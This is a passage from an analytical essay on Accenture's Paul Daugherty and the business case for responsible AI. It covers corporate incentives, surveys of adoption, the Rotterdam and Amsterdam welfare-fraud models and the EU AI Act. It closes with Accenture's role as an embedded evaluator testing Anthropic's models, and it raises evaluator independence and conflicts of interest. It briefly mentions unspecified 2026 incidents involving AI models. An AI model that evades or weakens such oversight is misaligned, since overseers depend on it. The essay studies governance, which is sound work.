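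A viewer raised this problem with Daugherty, asking why monopolies should care about trust. He replied that the large technology companies he dealt with were serious about finding the right way to apply AI but were moving very fast, and then made his remark about what isn't their job. His answer addressed the companies' sincerity rather than the incentives the viewer had asked about. He could have said that a monopoly still has to recruit staff and that it attracts regulators, although recruitment is a weaker reason than the threat of losing customers, and regulation is pressure from outside the market.

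Even where customers can leave, the argument justifies only governance that pays for itself. Once the bank has a program, it might consider an extra check that costs $500,000, saves the bank $200,000 and spares applicants $2 million in losses. The check would be responsible but unprofitable, and Daugherty's argument gives the bank no reason to pay for it. He is right that some governance is good business, but this doesn't show that the profitable amount is enough.

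The financial evidence is also weak. In the early 2024 survey, executives estimated that a single major AI incident would reduce their company's market value by 24% on average. They also predicted that AI-related revenue would rise by 18% if a company became a responsible AI "pioneer", the highest stage on Accenture's scale. These are guesses, and Accenture found that no company had reached that stage overall, so nobody could have observed the 18%. At the other extreme, Air Canada had to pay C$800, which is far less than the price of a compliance program, although it excludes legal costs and bad publicity.

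### What stops people inside companies

The comments Daugherty sent to NIST in 2021 are hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no conflict. In them, Accenture listed the obstacles it had met in helping clients manage AI risk. The first was that incentives to adopt AI quickly and compete "outpace incentives to manage risk". Senior leaders also often knew too little, risk management lacked skilled people and money, and companies trusted their systems too much without auditing them. Rules varied from place to place, few industries outside finance had defined governance processes, and the tools for managing risk lagged behind those that let ordinary employees use AI.

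Both statements can be true if Daugherty means a company's long-term interest and the comments describe what its managers feel today. A manager who launches a model early gets the credit this quarter, while the damage from a failure comes later and affects the whole company. But then the business argument is a reason for a company to govern AI responsibly, not evidence that it will.

More recent surveys support the 2021 comments. EY (2026) announced that autonomous AI use was outpacing oversight. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) found that, of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% admitted that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. In the IBM survey, 56% of executives said that if adoption got ahead of governance they would carry on within set risk limits, while 33% would wait.

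Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe the problem from the staff's point of view in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Two of the four authors, Chowdhury and Bogdana Rakova, worked at Accenture. Rakova was also at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, as was Jingying Yang. Henriette Cramer was at Spotify.

In late 2019 the researchers interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. All worked on responsible AI in some way, and the researchers excluded people who did only research. They found participants partly through recommendations from earlier ones, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Such a sample is good for learning what kinds of obstacles exist, but it can't show how common they are across companies.

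Eleven of the 26 participants did the work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and employers most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams measured clicks and new users over short periods, which were poor measures of harm to society. Responsibility was often unclear, and one participant described running into the question "Whose job is this?" Another, a volunteer data scientist, had seen ethical concerns but found that more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

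Most organisations acted only under pressure from outside, especially from bad press. Staff therefore learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. Some also argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. These staff were making Daugherty's business argument, and it sometimes helped. But the ProPublica question gives a company no reason to act when a harm is too well hidden for a reporter to find, and Daugherty's first premise has the same weakness.

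Executive ownership would help with some of this by settling whose job the work is, and a chief executive can change what performance reviews reward. But an executive who owns AI governance and also has a launch target faces the same pressure as everyone else. Groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran recommended that people at many levels, from employees to outside investors, be able to veto AI systems, and that other considerations not override the veto. Daugherty's program has mandatory controls, but he doesn't say who could use them to stop a project that the chief executive wants.

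### How many companies do it

If responsible AI pays as reliably as Daugherty says, many companies should have adopted it by now. He thinks few have, because too many still see it as a "feel-good thing" rather than a business issue. Estimates of adoption vary widely. The table gives figures from his two CXOTalk interviews, Accenture's early 2024 survey of 1,000 companies, and a 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, another consultancy.

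| Source | Share of companies | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Daugherty, March 2024 | Under 2% | Have a systematic compliance program |
| Accenture, early 2024 | About 7% | Reach the third of four stages, or higher, in measures against specific risks |
| Accenture, early 2024 | 14% | Reach the third stage on a combined score |
| Accenture, early 2024 | 72% | Reach the third stage, or higher, in leadership, governance and processes |
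| Daugherty, September 2025 | Under 20% | Have principles, processes, and tools to measure the results |
| BCG, 2025 | 25% | Have a "fully mature" framework |

Daugherty's two interviews don't establish that adoption rose tenfold between them. He attributed the first figure to Accenture's research, but called the second "probably a generous number" and said the truth was probably a lot less. The figures also use different criteria, which can change the result greatly. In one Accenture survey, the share ranges from 7% to 72%, depending on the score. That survey relied on what executives reported about their own companies. Accenture also left out companies with no responsible AI initiatives, which makes every share look higher.

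Other figures are also hard to compare. In August 2024, Accenture's announcement with Amazon put the share of companies that had "fully operationalized" responsible AI at 2%. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, written with Accenture, puts it at under 1%, but counts only companies that do so in a "comprehensive and anticipatory manner". BCG (2022) reported that 25% of companies had comprehensive programs, and in 2025 it reported that 25% were fully mature. When BCG compared the two years using one definition, the share rose from 16% to 25%.

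Accenture and BCG both sell help with responsible AI, and a low figure makes the market for it look larger. The 2% figure appeared in a product announcement. The figures may still be right, but the companies' commercial interest is a good reason to look for one from somebody else.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, covers 2,972 companies and draws on public disclosures and survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The UN Innovation Network's summary says that 44% reported having an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. Thomson Reuters adds that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one in ten assessed ethical or human rights effects.

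The data come largely from what companies publish, so a company that assesses its AI privately could be counted as doing nothing, and the 72% may be too high. An impact assessment is also only one part of the program Daugherty wants. The result still fits his broad claim that most companies fall well short, but it can't show whether the share governing AI properly is 2% or 20%.

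## Whether companies can be left to govern themselves

Daugherty wants companies to start governing AI before the law requires it, but he does not claim that they can be left to govern themselves. He also wants laws on AI, though he has said much less about what they should contain.

The fullest statement is in the comments attached to the letter that Daugherty signed in 2021. Accenture supported a risk-based approach to both standards and regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. It thought this would provide enough control where needed while constraining innovation as little as possible. It also backed voluntary consensus standards, which interested parties agree on and organisations may choose to follow, because they can develop along with the technology. It gave as an example the work on ethical design by IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Such standards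 are compatible with regulation, since a law can require a bank to test its lending model and a standard can describe how to do it.

In March 2024 Daugherty told CXOTalk that "we do need regulation around this". He expected governments to get some things wrong, but thought it was important to get some rules in place quickly. He opposed a ban on foundation models, partly because he didn't think it would work. He also expected Europe's AI Act to follow the path of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which many multinationals had adopted as their policy everywhere because it was so clearly defined. He mentioned fines of up to 3% of global revenue for companies that misuse AI to read people's emotions. The Act in fact allows fines of up to 7% for banned uses such as inferring employees' emotions at work.

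By September 2025 Daugherty's answer to CXOTalk had shrunk to one sentence, saying that regulation "needs to be balanced", encouraging innovation while preventing real harms such as deepfakes. He added that there was a lot more to say, so the change of tone may mean little. But almost everyone favours balance, and calling for it leaves open whether a regulator should be able to inspect an insurer's model, or whether a refused applicant should be able to sue.

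In a follow-up letter to NIST in April 2022, signed by its technologist Teresa Tung, Accenture again supported voluntary standards but also predicted that "emerging regulation will drive risk management approaches within organizations". That is probably right, and it is a less flattering account of corporate motives than Daugherty's argument that trust is good for business. Accenture also advised NIST to work closely with two business groups, the Business Roundtable and the Information Technology Industry Council. Companies know which standards are workable, but they also benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

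### Principles without enforcement

The best-known academic critics of corporate AI ethics address the corporate model in general, not Daugherty. The Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt observed in "Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI" (2019) that the many published sets of AI principles had come to resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them legal duties. Medicine has a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. A developer at an insurance company has no comparable duty to applicants, whose interests may conflict with the employer's.

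Daugherty's program partly meets this objection, because a company that runs one can discipline an engineer who skips a mandatory review. Mittelstadt himself wanted more attention to the ethics of organisations and less to that of individual developers. But the company still answers to nobody if it breaks its own principles.

The comparison with money laundering and corruption supports the critics more than it supports Daugherty. Banks run programs against money laundering because the law requires them to, and the penalties are large. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over its failures. A company that copies the training, records and audit reports but faces no outside penalty leaves out the enforcement behind them.

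Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology policy, argued in "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018) that companies can offer governments ethical commitments as a substitute for law. This is a form of ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to look responsible or prevent regulation without changing conduct. He also warned of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit it. His remedies included outside participation, independent oversight, a stable list of standards, and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law.

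Daugherty has asked for regulation, so the charge of using ethics to escape it doesn't fit him well. A company with a proper AI inventory can also more easily obey a law when one arrives. In "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against dismissing moral reasoning altogether because companies abuse it. It is hard to show that ethics talk displaces law, since nobody knows which laws would otherwise have passed. The EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024, after companies had spent years publishing principles.

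Wagner's remedies are still a useful test of Accenture's program, which does poorly on independent oversight because the executives who sponsor the program and the audit committee that hears about it all belong to the company. Daugherty's view that some principles may vary between companies and countries also leaves room for ethics shopping.

The third criticism concerns the employees whose job is to deal with ethical problems. In "Owning Ethics" (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley and found that they had to work within the industry's usual beliefs: that talented technologists are the best judges, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market determines what is possible. An ethics owner can easily get approval for a new tool or checklist, but will find it much harder to argue that the company should give up a profitable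 product.

This matches what Rakova and colleagues heard in their interviews with responsible AI staff. In Daugherty's favour, insiders can see a flawed design months before a regulator hears of it, and a mandatory control gives them more power than most of those interviewees had. The criticism suggests that ethics staff need something outside the company to point to, though it doesn't show that inside work is useless. An employee who can say "this is illegal" will win arguments that they would lose by quoting a principle.

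### Rotterdam's welfare model

One of Accenture's own projects shows what can go wrong when outsiders can't check a system. In 2017 the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a model, built with Accenture, to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Accenture promoted the work with the words "unbiased citizen outcomes". The city took over the model in 2018 and suspended it in 2021, after outside reviewers criticised it. In March 2023 WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis that found the model discriminated.

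The reporters had the model itself and data used to train it, which outsiders rarely get. The model gave each of roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, relationships, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' judgements about things like appearance. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. A high score could lead to an investigation in which officials went through the person's bank statements or visited their home, but the score itself didn't prove fraud or stop anyone's payments.

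To see what drove the scores, the reporters fed the model invented profiles and changed their characteristics. If two profiles differ only in gender and get different scores, gender must have caused the difference. Women, parents, younger people and people who struggled with Dutch tended to score higher. Command of Dutch is closely tied to migration and ethnic background, so it can act as a proxy for them, as a postcode can for race. For some caseworkers' comments, the model took into account only whether a comment existed, not whether it was favourable.

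According to WIRED, Accenture replied that it had delivered a "start-up" model to the city when its contract ended in 2018. That defence is relevant because Rotterdam ran the model for about three more years, and the reporters' analysis can't show how much of the fault came from Accenture's original design. The analysis also can't show how many people the city investigated because of their gender or language, or test Accenture's compliance program, which Daugherty says began around 2021. The fairness tool came out earlier, but only in 2018, the year of the handover.

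Daugherty, though, holds both those who design a system and those who choose to use it responsible. In Rotterdam these were partly different organisations, so by his standard both bore some responsibility, even after the handover. The welfare recipients couldn't take their claims to another city hall, and they had no way to check whether the outcomes were unbiased, as promised.

### Comparing the model with people

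A defender of such a model could say that caseworkers are biased too. In a 2022 letter to NIST, Accenture proposed a "human-baseline approach" of judging an AI system against the human process it replaces. In its example, a system reviews medical claims with 90% accuracy while staff might manage only 75%, so looking only at the system's 10% error rate would be misleading.

That is a sensible rule, but total accuracy is the wrong measure if the errors fall on different people. Suppose there are 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them from people who speak the local language badly. Staff who are 75% accurate with everyone make 2,500 errors, 250 of them in this group. The system makes 1,000 errors, 400 of them in this group. It cuts total errors by 60% but increases errors in this group by 60%. A fair comparison has to measure each group separately and account for how easily people can get errors corrected.

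Amsterdam tried to make that kind of comparison with Smart Check, a project meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, leaving out gender and nationality. It also hired outside consultants and tested for bias. The city consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which still opposed the project.

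The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers reduced the gap by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. In 2023, the city ran a pilot on real applications, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam dropped the project after spending about €500,000.

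Amsterdam followed most of the advice Daugherty gives companies, and its model still failed, which a sceptic can take as evidence that some decisions shouldn't be automated in this way. But the process worked, because the city tested the model under real conditions and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for years. It is less certain that a company would have stopped, since Amsterdam had no revenue to lose by cancelling, its officials answered to an elected council, and reporters were following the project.

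### What European law now requires

The EU's AI Act replaces some of this goodwill with legal duties. It already bans certain uses, such as social scoring, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as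 medical devices.

A model like Rotterdam's would probably count as high-risk, so a European city could run one for another year without meeting those duties, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. Even after that, providers will assess their own compliance for most listed uses, including credit scoring. Unlike in voluntary self-governance, an authority can demand the records and impose a penalty if the assessment was wrong. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to build something very like Daugherty's program, and adds the outside enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing.

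### An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates

The Act doesn't require an AI developer to let outsiders watch a model during training. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily in September 2026 and chose Accenture as the outside observer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the arrangement. Daugherty had retired from Accenture by then.

Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Most outside evaluators have much less access. Embedded evaluators can watch a model being developed, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to the people involved. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture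 each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

This kind of access lets an evaluator study how a model behaves and ask staff why they missed a warning. A reviewer could not have foreseen the 2026 incidents with Anthropic's own models without studying how those models behave. Anthropic also says that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is a better position than Daugherty's view that it is not the model makers' job to provide responsibility and trust.

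The rules for embedded evaluators are much less developed than their access. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should be able to see or how they should report their findings. There is also no settled system for paying them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. Under a pooled system, several developers could pay into a fund that chose the evaluators, so that no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

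Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in a Claude model, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues use every day and help clients adopt.

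A month after the deal, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can fairly argue that it does not depend on Anthropic financially. Even if Anthropic's minimum of $1 billion all went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But the people running the Claude business group depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture as a whole does, and operational dependence is harder to deny when so many staff work with Claude.

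Financial auditing had the same problem. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and in 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, though it had separated before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling most other services to the public companies they audit. AI evaluation has no such rule. If it did, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and helping clients adopt it.

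Using several evaluators reduces the risk. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. If METR reported a danger that Accenture had missed or played down, outsiders could ask why. This works only if both organizations see enough of the same evidence and can publish what they find, and for now no outside standard guarantees either condition.
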